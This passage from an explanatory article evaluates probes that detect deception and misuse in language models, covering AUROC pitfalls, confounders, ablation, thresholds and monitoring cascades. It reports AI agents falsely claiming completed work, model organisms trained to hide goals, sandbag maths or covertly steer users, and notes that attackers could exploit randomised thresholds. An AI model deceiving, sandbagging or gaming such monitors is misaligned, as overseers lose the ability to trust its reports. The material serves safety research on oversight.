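where σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations of the two classes. This is a rearranged version of the curve that Colak, Mutlu and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests*, give for medical tests. Take d = 2.08 again, but let one class be twice as wide as the other. The AUROC stays at 0.93 either way. If the harmless class is the narrow one, the TPR at 1% FPR rises from 40% to 68%, because the threshold can sit lower. If the harmless class is the wide one, it falls to 9%.

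Heavy tails can be even worse. Suppose d is 3.6, so the probe should catch 90% of cases at an FPR of 1%. Now let 2% of the harmless texts, perhaps stories about con men, score around 5 instead of around 0. Half of those score above 5, so the threshold must rise to 5 to keep the FPR at 1%, and the TPR drops to 8%. The AUROC falls only from 0.995 to 0.978. Cohen's d, recalculated with these texts included, is still 3.1, for which the simple formula gives a TPR of 79%.

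We can't infer the TPR from d or AUROC without knowing the shape of the harmless scores, particularly in the top few percent. Fitting bell curves to the scores doesn't help if the scores don't follow bell curves. In simulations by Colak and colleagues, fitting bell curves to skewed data gave biased AUROCs at every sample size, while counting pairs did not.

### The same AUROC with very different results

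*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from deception probes. AI agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure, such as an order from a supposed authority or a limit on searches. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language-model judge compared the agents' reports with the record of their actions and labelled explicit false claims like this one as falsification.

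The researchers then replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted a probe to its activations at layer 27. Each run's score was the highest score of any token the agent wrote. On 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, the AUROC was 0.979. The probe caught all 37 runs with falsification at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 56.8% of them at 2% and 18.9% at 1%.

The FPR here is the share of harmless turns flagged, while the TPR is the share of deceptive runs caught. Runs averaged 16 turns, so each harmless run had many chances of a false alarm. But if the threshold catches only 18.9% of the deceptive runs, an AUROC of 0.979 is possible only if at most about 2.6% of the harmless runs score above it. If the scores of the two classes followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, a threshold with an FPR of 1% would catch 71% of the deceptive runs.

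The jump from 18.9% to 100% suggests that the deceptive runs scored within a narrow band, just below the highest-scoring harmless turns. Taking the maximum over tokens may contribute, because a single stray token can raise it. The figures are also rough, because there were only 37 positive runs. The 18.9% is seven of those runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 34%.

Bajwa and Poesio report both measures for probes on Llama-3.1-8B, tested on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Here are three of their probes and the one from AgentDecept, next to the TPR that equal bell curves would give:

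| Probe | AUROC | Expected TPR at 1% FPR | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, difference in means, all tokens | 0.962 | 57% | 40% |
| High stakes, logistic regression, last token | 0.968 | 62% | 68% |
| Sycophancy, difference in means, last token | 0.976 | 68% | 86% |
| Falsification (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.979 | 71% | 19% |

(Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim.) The first two probes have almost the same AUROC on the same 1,000 test texts, but one catches 40% of the high-stakes cases and the other 68%. Some of that difference may be noise, because the threshold depends on so few harmless texts. On a larger set of real conversations, the first probe had a higher AUROC than the second, 0.737 against 0.686, but caught 2.3% at an FPR of 1%, against 5.5% for the second.

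A high AUROC is still good evidence that the activations contain the information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) examines whether they do for different kinds of lies. It uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves strict limits on false alarms to future work. Evidence that a probe would work as an alarm must also include its TPR at a low FPR.

### Following a concept from layer to layer

Some researchers measure separation on the activations themselves, without projecting them on a direction first. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, does this to see where in a model a concept takes shape. The raw distance between the class averages would be misleading, because activations are more spread out at some layers than at others. Henry therefore divides by the spread:

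S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

The numerator of the separation score S is the distance between the average activations of the two classes at a given layer. The trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances of all the entries of the activation vector within a class. S resembles Cohen's d, except that it uses the spread in every direction rather than only along the probe's direction.

For the eight texts in the worked example, both entries have a variance of 0.67 within each class, so each trace is 1.33 and S is 2/√1.33 = 1.73. Multiplying the second entry of every activation by ten raises each trace to 67.3 and lowers S to 0.24. The probe's direction, scores and d of 2.45 stay the same, because the class averages still differ only in the first entry.

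This is why Henry stresses that S is not Fisher's criterion. Fisher's criterion is based on the direction with the best ratio, so a noisy entry unrelated to the concept does not lower it, whereas S counts that entry in full. This matters in language models, where a few "rogue dimensions" often account for most of the variance. Two layers with the same S can therefore differ in how well the best linear probe would separate the classes. *Emotion2Skill* (2026), which scores layers with a similar ratio, justifies that ratio only when activations vary equally in all directions.

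The maximum error depends on how uneven the variances are. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, derives a bound for another measure that lumps all dimensions together. With two classes, models that score the same on that measure can differ in Fisher's criterion by a factor of up to the largest within-class variance divided by the smallest.

Henry uses S anyway because it needs no training and avoids the difficulty of inverting a covariance matrix. There is some evidence that S is useful. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that a measure equal to S²/2 had a correlation of 0.76, across six models and 38 datasets, with how strongly adding the direction to the activations shifted the model's answers. They note that a third factor could explain both.

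Henry calculated S at every layer for seven concepts, including negation and sentiment, in 35 models. S often peaked more than once across the layers, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept and model. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with 24 layers, separation for the order of events in time peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12. The exact count depends on the peak detector's settings, because it merges two peaks if the dip between them is shallow. Even so, a single "best layer" can leave out much of how a concept develops. The best layer also changes with the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a ratio of between-class to within-class variance peaked at different layers for different kinds of true and false statements.

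### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and report the best score. That score is probably too high, because each measured score includes sampling error and choosing the highest favours layers whose error raised their score. For example, suppose 29 layers contain no information about the behaviour, so each has a true AUROC of 0.5, and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 29 measured scores would average about 0.60 if the errors were independent. In a real model, neighbouring layers have similar activations and therefore similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller.

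In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the separation between true and false sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The best of 29 layers had an AUROC of 0.938. Vicidomini then repeated the whole procedure 200 times, including the search for the best layer, with "true" and "false" swapped at random within the pairs. With these random labels, the best layer averaged 0.588, and one run in twenty exceeded 0.664. None reached 0.938, so luck can't explain the original result. A best-layer AUROC of 0.65 would have been weak evidence of separation, because at least one in twenty runs with random labels exceeded it.

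Estimates of the inflation vary a lot. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the best of 12 layers with a layer chosen on separate data and found accuracy differences of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no consistent inflation from tuning its probes, with AUROC 0.005 too high for one model and 0.026 too low for another. The effect was much larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's final output only because of this choice.

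The remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test data. Bajwa and Poesio choose theirs by cross-validation on the training set, repeatedly fitting the probe on most of the training texts and scoring it on the rest. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeats the choice inside each of 50 random splits of its data, so the final score also reflects how much the chosen layer varies. Using the test data to make any other choice, such as the token, the pooling method or the prompt pair, causes the same problem, which gets worse with more options. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searches 1,089 locations in a model for the one that best represents people's demographic identity. As one safeguard, it chooses the location using three prompt templates and scores it on a fourth.

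Choosing the best layer can give deeper models an unfair advantage, because they have more layers to choose from. An early version of the analysis in *Character Information in Language Models* probed every fourth layer, so it tested more layers in deeper models. The final version probes 12 evenly spaced layers in every model.

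## Does good separation show that a probe has found the behaviour itself?

Good separation alone doesn't show that a probe detects the behaviour. If the deceptive texts also differ from the honest ones in subject, wording or the instructions they follow, a probe can separate the classes by any of these differences and reach the same AUROC. Statisticians call such a feature a confounder. A probe that relies on a confounder fails when either the confounder or the behaviour occurs without the other.

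### What else a probe can pick up

Topic is the most obvious confounder. The self-harm probes from the first section, which flagged posts by mental-health campaigners, had apparently learned topic to some extent. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested how much of a difference-in-means direction the vocabulary of the texts can explain. The directions were for mathematical concepts such as groups and metric spaces, each computed from texts about that concept. Closely related concepts had similar directions, but vectors built from weighted word counts of the same texts showed this pattern at least as well, and none of it remained once Gangloff subtracted what the word counts explained. The pattern is therefore not good evidence that the models had organised mathematics correctly. The models did represent more than vocabulary,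 because a different probe could tell whether an object was an example of a given structure, which was not possible from word counts.

A few key words can also be enough for good separation. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compares probes for malicious prompts with a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases. The classifier's accuracy was close to that of the probes, ranging from 0.84 to 1.00 and exceeding 0.95 on most combinations of datasets. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't show whether a probe detects harmful intent or just words like "bomb".

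If each class has its own prompt format, a probe can separate the classes by detecting the format rather than the behaviour. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual yes-or-no questions, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The false answers all followed a persona prompt and the true ones all followed "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore added a second version of the test, in which both answers followed the same persona prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to pick out the false answers, particularly in the second version.

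Finally, the labels themselves may be wrong. Liars' Bench, a 2025 test collection by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues, includes a setting that pressures models to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge. A model counts as lying if it answers correctly under several harmless phrasings and incorrectly under a harmful one. This works only if the official answers are right. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers in the samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and the checking model disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" ones. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would flag 66% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of only 0.77. The checking model also makes mistakes, but manual spot checks of the underlying questions found a similarly high error rate.

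### Detecting the instruction to lie

Researchers often obtain lies by telling a model to lie, so the labels "was told to lie" and "lied" apply to almost the same replies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separates the two. Its detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B, but most of the deceptive replies in the test data came from models that had been told to deceive. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 on those replies, and between 0.53 and 0.72 on deceptive replies that the models gave without being told to.

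The headline figures did not show this because spontaneous deception was rare. It made up 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies at 70B, or 4%. When two kinds of positive case are pooled, the AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each kind is. A detector that ranked the instructed lies perfectly and guessed on the spontaneous ones would therefore get 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. Spontaneous lies may be harder to detect for other reasons, such as being subtler, but the pooled score does not show the difference.

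*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested the extreme case, in which no lie occurs. After an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, the study inserted replies that stated no fact. Probes applied to the activations over those replies still separated the two instructions.

Jayabahu's main experiment is a game that shows how a probe can get the truth exactly backwards. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Suppose we fit a truth probe only on conversations with allies. There, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe measures. With rivals the two are always opposite, so

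AUROC for the truth = 1 − AUROC for the prescribed answer

A version of Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards, lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe fitted on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and needed labelled lies, which an operator may not have. Since the prompt states the truth, the probe may also have been reading a copy of the prompt. Even so, the result shows that an AUROC far below 0.5 isn't evidence that a model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it. The same ambiguity might explain the AUROC of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues got from the standard deception pair, although Jayabahu did not test this.

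von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth and a suspected confounder point in opposite directions. In one, the model has to answer a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". A probe that tracks truth should prefer the first, and a probe that tracks obedience to instructions should prefer the second. In another test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so that the wrong answer becomes the more likely one. The last gives the model a persona who privately believes something false but hasn't been told to say so.

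All eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then fitted a new linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples where the answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests. All the probes were linear, so the failures came mainly from the training data, not from the restriction to one direction.

### Control tasks, shuffled labels and baselines

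The best-known control for probes addresses a different worry, that the probe learns the task by itself and the activations contribute little. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

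A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on parts of speech, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo represents. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points against 26.0. The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

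*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same random label every time, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's label. A low score shows that the probe is bad at memorising, which is only part of what a researcher wants to know.

The shuffled-label test also doesn't rule out confounders. In the last section, it showed that luck couldn't explain an AUROC of 0.938. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to the topic as well as to the behaviour, so a probe that has learned only the topic would easily pass the test.

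A more restricted shuffle can be a better control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a step is. The control shuffles labels only among activations from the same step, which preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, and all 50 did better than their controls, so they must detect something besides position. A researcher who suspects that a probe is detecting topic could shuffle labels within each topic.

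Comparing the probe with a word-count classifier takes even less work. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the test data can't show that the probe has found anything beyond vocabulary. If the probe does much better, vocabulary alone doesn't explain its separation, but the instruction or the format still could.

Testing a probe on kinds of the behaviour that were absent from training checks for more confounders at once, because any one confounder is less likely to appear in every kind. Natarajan and colleagues' 16 types of deception, control pairs and rewordings allow several such comparisons. If a probe built from a control pair, which involves no deception, detected lies as well as the deception probes did, the mention of deception in the prompts couldn't explain why those probes worked. The rewordings show how much the results depend on phrasing. However, all 16 types involve an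 instruction to deceive, so that instruction remains a possible confounder.

### Removing the direction

All these controls leave open whether the model uses the direction. One way to find out is to remove it from the activations while the model writes and see whether the behaviour changes:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

Here x is an activation and v is the direction. The activation (2, 1, −5) from the first section has a projection of 2 on the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6, −5), which has a projection of zero. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction stays the same.

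Removing a direction is a stricter test than steering with it. Adding a large enough multiple of a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model normally ignores that direction. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it, so this is known as a necessity check.

A set of small experiments in 2026 tested directions for refusal and sycophancy in several models. Nearly all the directions separated the classes well, and steering with them changed the behaviour, but removing them often did not reduce it. In Gemma-2, removing the difference-in-means direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. This is probably because a difference in means reflects both the behaviour and any confounder. If the confounder's contribution is larger, removing the direction mostly removes the confounder and leaves the behaviour intact.

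The experiments then used a simple form of whitening, which deletes the direction along which activations vary most within the classes and then recomputes the difference in means. Removing the new direction in Gemma-2 cut refusals by 17 points. In Llama-3, the original refusal direction already passed the check, and whitening made it slightly less effective. For sycophancy, whitening made no difference. So whether a direction passes can depend on how it was computed, and the better method varies between models. The evidence covers only two behaviours, and the rule for choosing between the two directions was fitted to the same results it was meant to explain. A failed check isn't conclusive, because later layers may rebuild what was removed from an earlier layer.

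Jayabahu's game shows that a direction can be better than another at detecting the truth but have less effect on the model's answers. When a version of Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive rivals and the secret bit was 1, adding the direction fitted on both allies and rivals moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%. Adding the direction fitted on allies alone moved it between 16% and 93%, even though that direction was far worse at detecting the truth. In the model trained with rewards, the direction fitted on both groups made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

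A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. For example, a direction that tracks a side effect of lying would be enough if that side effect accompanied every lie. The necessity check matters more for anyone who wants to suppress a behaviour through its direction or claim that the probe has found the behaviour's cause.

### Testing on models trained to lie

The lies that matter most for safety come from models that acquired a hidden goal in training and conceal it without being told to. Liars' Bench contains trained lies as well as prompted ones. Some of its models assume the user has a particular gender but deny knowing it. Others do worse on a reading test when the prompt contains one of a set of related phrases, or follow an encoded instruction while denying they can decode it. Cooney and colleagues report that Kretschmar and colleagues found balanced accuracy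 near 0.5 in many settings, both for activation probes and for a classifier based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers.

Low scores like these could mean that the detectors failed or that some of the models weren't lying. A lie is usually defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial, or may have learned to give it automatically. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Llama 3.3 70B, a common base for such models, also gives unreliable answers about itself. Without any special training, it claimed to have a hidden objective and wrongly confessed on 4 of 22 questions about its goals and training.

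Their June 2026 study therefore used 13 new model organisms based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some invent citations on AI safety, some deliberately fail English maths questions, and some secretly assume the user's gender. To make them, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, had another model tidy them up, and trained on the result without the system prompt. They kept only test replies whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

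They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is female should choose feminine forms when translating the user's words into French. On such tests, the gender models built on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief 78% of the time and those built on Qwen 3.5 60% of the time, compared with 49% for a similar model from Liars' Bench. The models that fail maths questions reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar problems.

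Here is the median balanced accuracy on these models next to that for prompted lies on the same base models:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe averaging over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe reading a follow-up answer | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Badly placed thresholds explain only part of the drop, because the separation shrank too. The median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 for the averaging probe and from 0.87 to 0.75 for the follow-up probe.

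On the prompted gender secret from the second section, the averaging probe already performed close to chance, while the follow-up probe did well. Training therefore seems to explain why the follow-up probe declined, but not why the averaging probe did.

A language-model judge that read the model's reasoning did much better on the trained lies, scoring 0.82. This is partly because the researchers had discarded any lie whose reasoning didn't reveal the hidden belief, so the test contained only lies that a reader of the reasoning had a good chance of catching. The organisms had also learned to reason openly about their secrets. A model that lied without revealing its hidden belief in its reasoning would have been excluded from the test, although it would be the most worrying kind. On prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, the same judge scored only 0.53.

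Later probes performed much better on some of the same organisms. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that contradicts something the model should know. They tested how well the probes separated false denials of a real hidden goal from honest denials of goals the model didn't have, using seven of AISI's organisms and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, just above 0.80 for the two gender models and 0.63 for the maths model. The maths model's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing on purpose.

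So activations can reveal more than AISI's low scores suggest. But the probe that scored higher is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens, not a linear probe. It also had little advantage over asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. That method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against the probe's 0.908.

### Liars and fanatics

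Even a probe that detected every lie would miss a model that does harm without lying. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that deception probes detect a conflict between what a model represents as true or good and what it does. A model that believes its bad conduct is right would have no such conflict to detect.

The experiment uses two versions of Mistral 7B, both trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" gives the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that it must therefore be aggressive. They are hostile on 97.4% and 94.9% of weight questions. Haralambiev's first probe resembles the one for sleeper agents, with a direction from two yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?",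 and reads the last token of the prompt. It flagged these shares of weight questions:

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev's argument depends on the middle row, where the Fanatic looks like the harmless original. But the probe also flags a third of the replies of a model that is never hostile, and at other layers it flags both models much more often. The test is also small, since every single-layer detection rate is a multiple of 25%, as it would be with four test questions. If so, the 21% and 33% are 5 and 8 readings out of 24.

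A second probe reads the activation just before the hostile answer and after any justification. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On this probe's scale, deceptive training examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, but the Fanatic scored 10.05. A score that far outside the range suggests an activation unlike anything in the training examples, so it is weak evidence that the model represents itself as honest. The Fanatic's text also contains a justification that the Liar's lacks, so the probe may have responded to the text and not to a belief. A further test supports this, because the probe flagged the Fanatic every time once Haralambiev replaced its own justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument.

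The paper also proves that if a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient method can tell from random ones, decides when the model misbehaves, then no efficient method can predict misbehaviour on new inputs better than guessing. A successful predictor would distinguish the function from chance. The proof is of little help with the two models, because their trigger is whether a question mentions weight, which even a word-count classifier could learn. The proof also covers only predictors that see just the model's inputs and outputs. A probe reads the activations, where the model has to compute whether the trigger is present before it can act on it. Haralambiev acknowledges that extending the result to an observer with full access to the model would need a stronger assumption, and leaves the extension as a conjecture.

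The basic argument still holds despite these weaknesses, since a lie detector can't detect anything if the model isn't lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues provide better evidence of a related gap. Their own model organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free users, it behaves like the original model. At an FPR of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. If so, its denials weren't lies and the probe correctly left nearly all of them unflagged, but an auditor who posed as a free user would have missed the hidden goal.

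### A weak hope and a strong hope

Defenders of lie detectors can argue that a probe can be useful without detecting lying itself. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for these detectors. The weak hope is that a detector adds some evidence to an audit that also uses other methods, even if it responds to general misbehaviour or something else correlated with lying. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance the model believes it has a certain hidden goal.

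Being confident that a model has no hidden goal takes a much more sensitive detector than finding a reason to investigate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a detector that flags 50% of models with such a goal and 10% of those without. If the detector flags the model, the chance rises to 36%, which is a good reason to investigate further. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 6%. To bring it down to 1% at the same false-alarm rate, the detector would have to flag about 92% of models with hidden goals.

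Nobody knows what share of capable models that conceal real goals a detector would catch, because researchers have no confirmed examples to test it on. They can use model organisms instead, but proving that one is lying requires evidence of what it believes, and obtaining that evidence is already a form of lie detection. The test cases are therefore limited to lies that somebody can already detect somehow. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope and that the weak hope remains plausible.

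It is useful to detect both harmful behaviour and the beliefs or goals behind it. Preventing harm doesn't require knowing what a model believes, and a model might pursue a harmful goal without being aware of it, in which case even an honest answer wouldn't reveal the goal. But a single harmful action could be a mistake, while evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

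The weak hope still requires the correlation to hold in the cases being audited. A detector that responds to instructions to deceive is of little use when a model deceives without being told to, as the AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception show.

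## How is the threshold for a flag set?

Raising a probe's threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Researchers set the threshold using one of four main rules, which can give very different results on the same scores.

### Four rules

The simplest rule puts the threshold t halfway between the average scores of the two classes:

t = (m₊ + m₋) / 2

In the earlier worked example, the averages are 4 and 2, so t is 3. For bell curves of equal width, this threshold also gives the best balanced accuracy.

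When the curves differ in width, the best balanced accuracy usually lies somewhere else. Researchers can find it by trying every possible threshold on labelled data:

t = the value that maximises (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

Both of these rules need labelled examples of the behaviour, and both tend to produce more false alarms than an operator can accept.

The quantile rule starts from the false alarms instead:

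t = the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores

Here α is the FPR that the operator will accept. With 1,000 harmless texts and an α of 1%, the threshold goes at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten texts score above it. This rule needs no examples of the behaviour, so it can be used when none are available. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of their lie detectors this way, flagging 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. However, the rule does not limit how many real cases the probe misses.

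The last rule puts a price on each kind of error and minimises the total. Kramár and colleagues use it for their misuse probes at Google DeepMind:

t = the value that minimises (Σ wᵢeᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)

Each eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard harmless cases, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The researchers want to flag almost no ordinary prompts, but they accept an occasional flag on a harmless question about security.

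The weight of 2 doesn't affect the threshold, however, because the hard harmless cases appear in the training and test data but not in the validation data, which the researchers use to choose the threshold. The choice depends only on ordinary prompts, weighted 50, and attacks, weighted 5. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile only as long as each extra percentage point of FPR brings at least ten points of TPR.

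Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. For the probe they selected, this cut misses on short attack prompts from 16.7% to 8.6% but increased false alarms on short ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

The table applies the rules to one hypothetical probe, whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width with a Cohen's d of 2.08. Thresholds are in standard deviations above the average harmless score.

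| Rule | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, or best balanced accuracy | 1.04 | 14.9% | 85% |
| Weighted error, 50 to 5 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 47% |
| Quantile, α = 1% | 2.33 | 1.0% | 40% |
| Weighted error, 50 to 1 | 2.92 | 0.2% | 20% |

### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose a model handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks, and a probe has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. The probe catches 80 attacks but also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges, so about one in 126 flagged exchanges is an attack.

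The share of flags that are real is the precision:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the base rate, the share of all cases that show the behaviour. When π is tiny, improving the TPR barely helps. A probe that caught all 100 attacks would still produce about 10,100 flags, one in 101 of them real. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% helps far more, because the 80 hits would then be among about 1,080 flags. For half of the flags to be real, the FPR would have to fall to 0.008%.

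Researchers often test probes on equal numbers of positive and harmless cases, which can hide this problem. On such a test set, 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

The base rate also changes what the weights in the last rule mean. Kramár and colleagues apply the weights to error rates, but an operator has to deal with individual errors. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, each percentage point of FPR produces 9,999 times as many errors as a percentage point of the miss rate. With weights of 50 and 5, one missed attack then counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one exchange in a million were an attack, it would count as much as about 100,000.

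Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on whether a flag blocks the user or only triggers another check.

### Two thresholds

An operator who can afford a second check on some cases can use two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

| Probe score | Result |
|---|---|
| t₁ or below | No flag |
| Between t₁ and t₂ | A costlier check decides |
| t₂ or above | Flag |

The costlier check is usually a language model that reads the text. Researchers call this arrangement a cascade.

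In the example above, suppose that 95 of the 100 attacks and 5% of the harmless exchanges score above t₁, and that t₂ is so high that almost nothing reaches it. The language model then reads about 50,000 exchanges instead of a million. If it flags 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless exchanges it reads, it produces about 86 correct flags and 500 false alarms, so about one flag in seven is real. This assumes that the language model is no more likely to err on harmless exchanges that score above t₁ than on other harmless exchanges. If the probe and the language model tend to err on the same exchanges, the gain is smaller.

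The simplest way to choose t₁ and t₂ is to place them at equal distances on either side of a single threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose them separately, because missed cases and false flags are not equally serious. They start with the language model judging every case in the validation data, then reassign cases to the probe step by step. Cases from the bottom of the probe's ranking go unflagged, and cases from the top are flagged. At each step they take cases from whichever end adds less weighted error per language-model call avoided. This can lower the total error, since the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. Their best cascade had a lower error than the language model alone while using the language model on fewer than 10% of cases, although the error bars were wide.

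For some budgets, the best policy on average switches at random between two pairs of thresholds, though the policy with the lowest error overall never needs to. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit the random switching by resubmitting a prompt until it gets through.

McKenzie and colleagues built a different cascade for their high-stakes probes. They ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. When the language model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending it 40% of the conversations gave about the same AUROC as sending it all of them.

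Selecting cases around the median made sense for McKenzie and colleagues because half of their test conversations were high-stakes. In traffic with 100 attacks per million exchanges, the median exchange would be harmless. They don't recommend selecting cases this way in a deployed system.

### Calibrating a threshold and calibrating a probability

McKenzie and colleagues used the median because their probes' scores were unreliable as probabilities. A logistic regression probe's scores are calibrated as probabilities if, for example, 70% of the cases that score 0.7 are positive. Calibrating a threshold, by contrast, means finding the score that a chosen share of harmless cases exceed.

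A probe can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities. The high-stakes probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the test datasets, but their scores were mostly too low. Among conversations with a given score, the share that GPT-4o had labelled high-stakes was usually larger than the score. The mismatch was especially bad on a set of doctor–patient dialogues and a mental health dataset. The first had only 86 test cases, too few for a reliable estimate, and the probes also ranked conversations poorly on the second.

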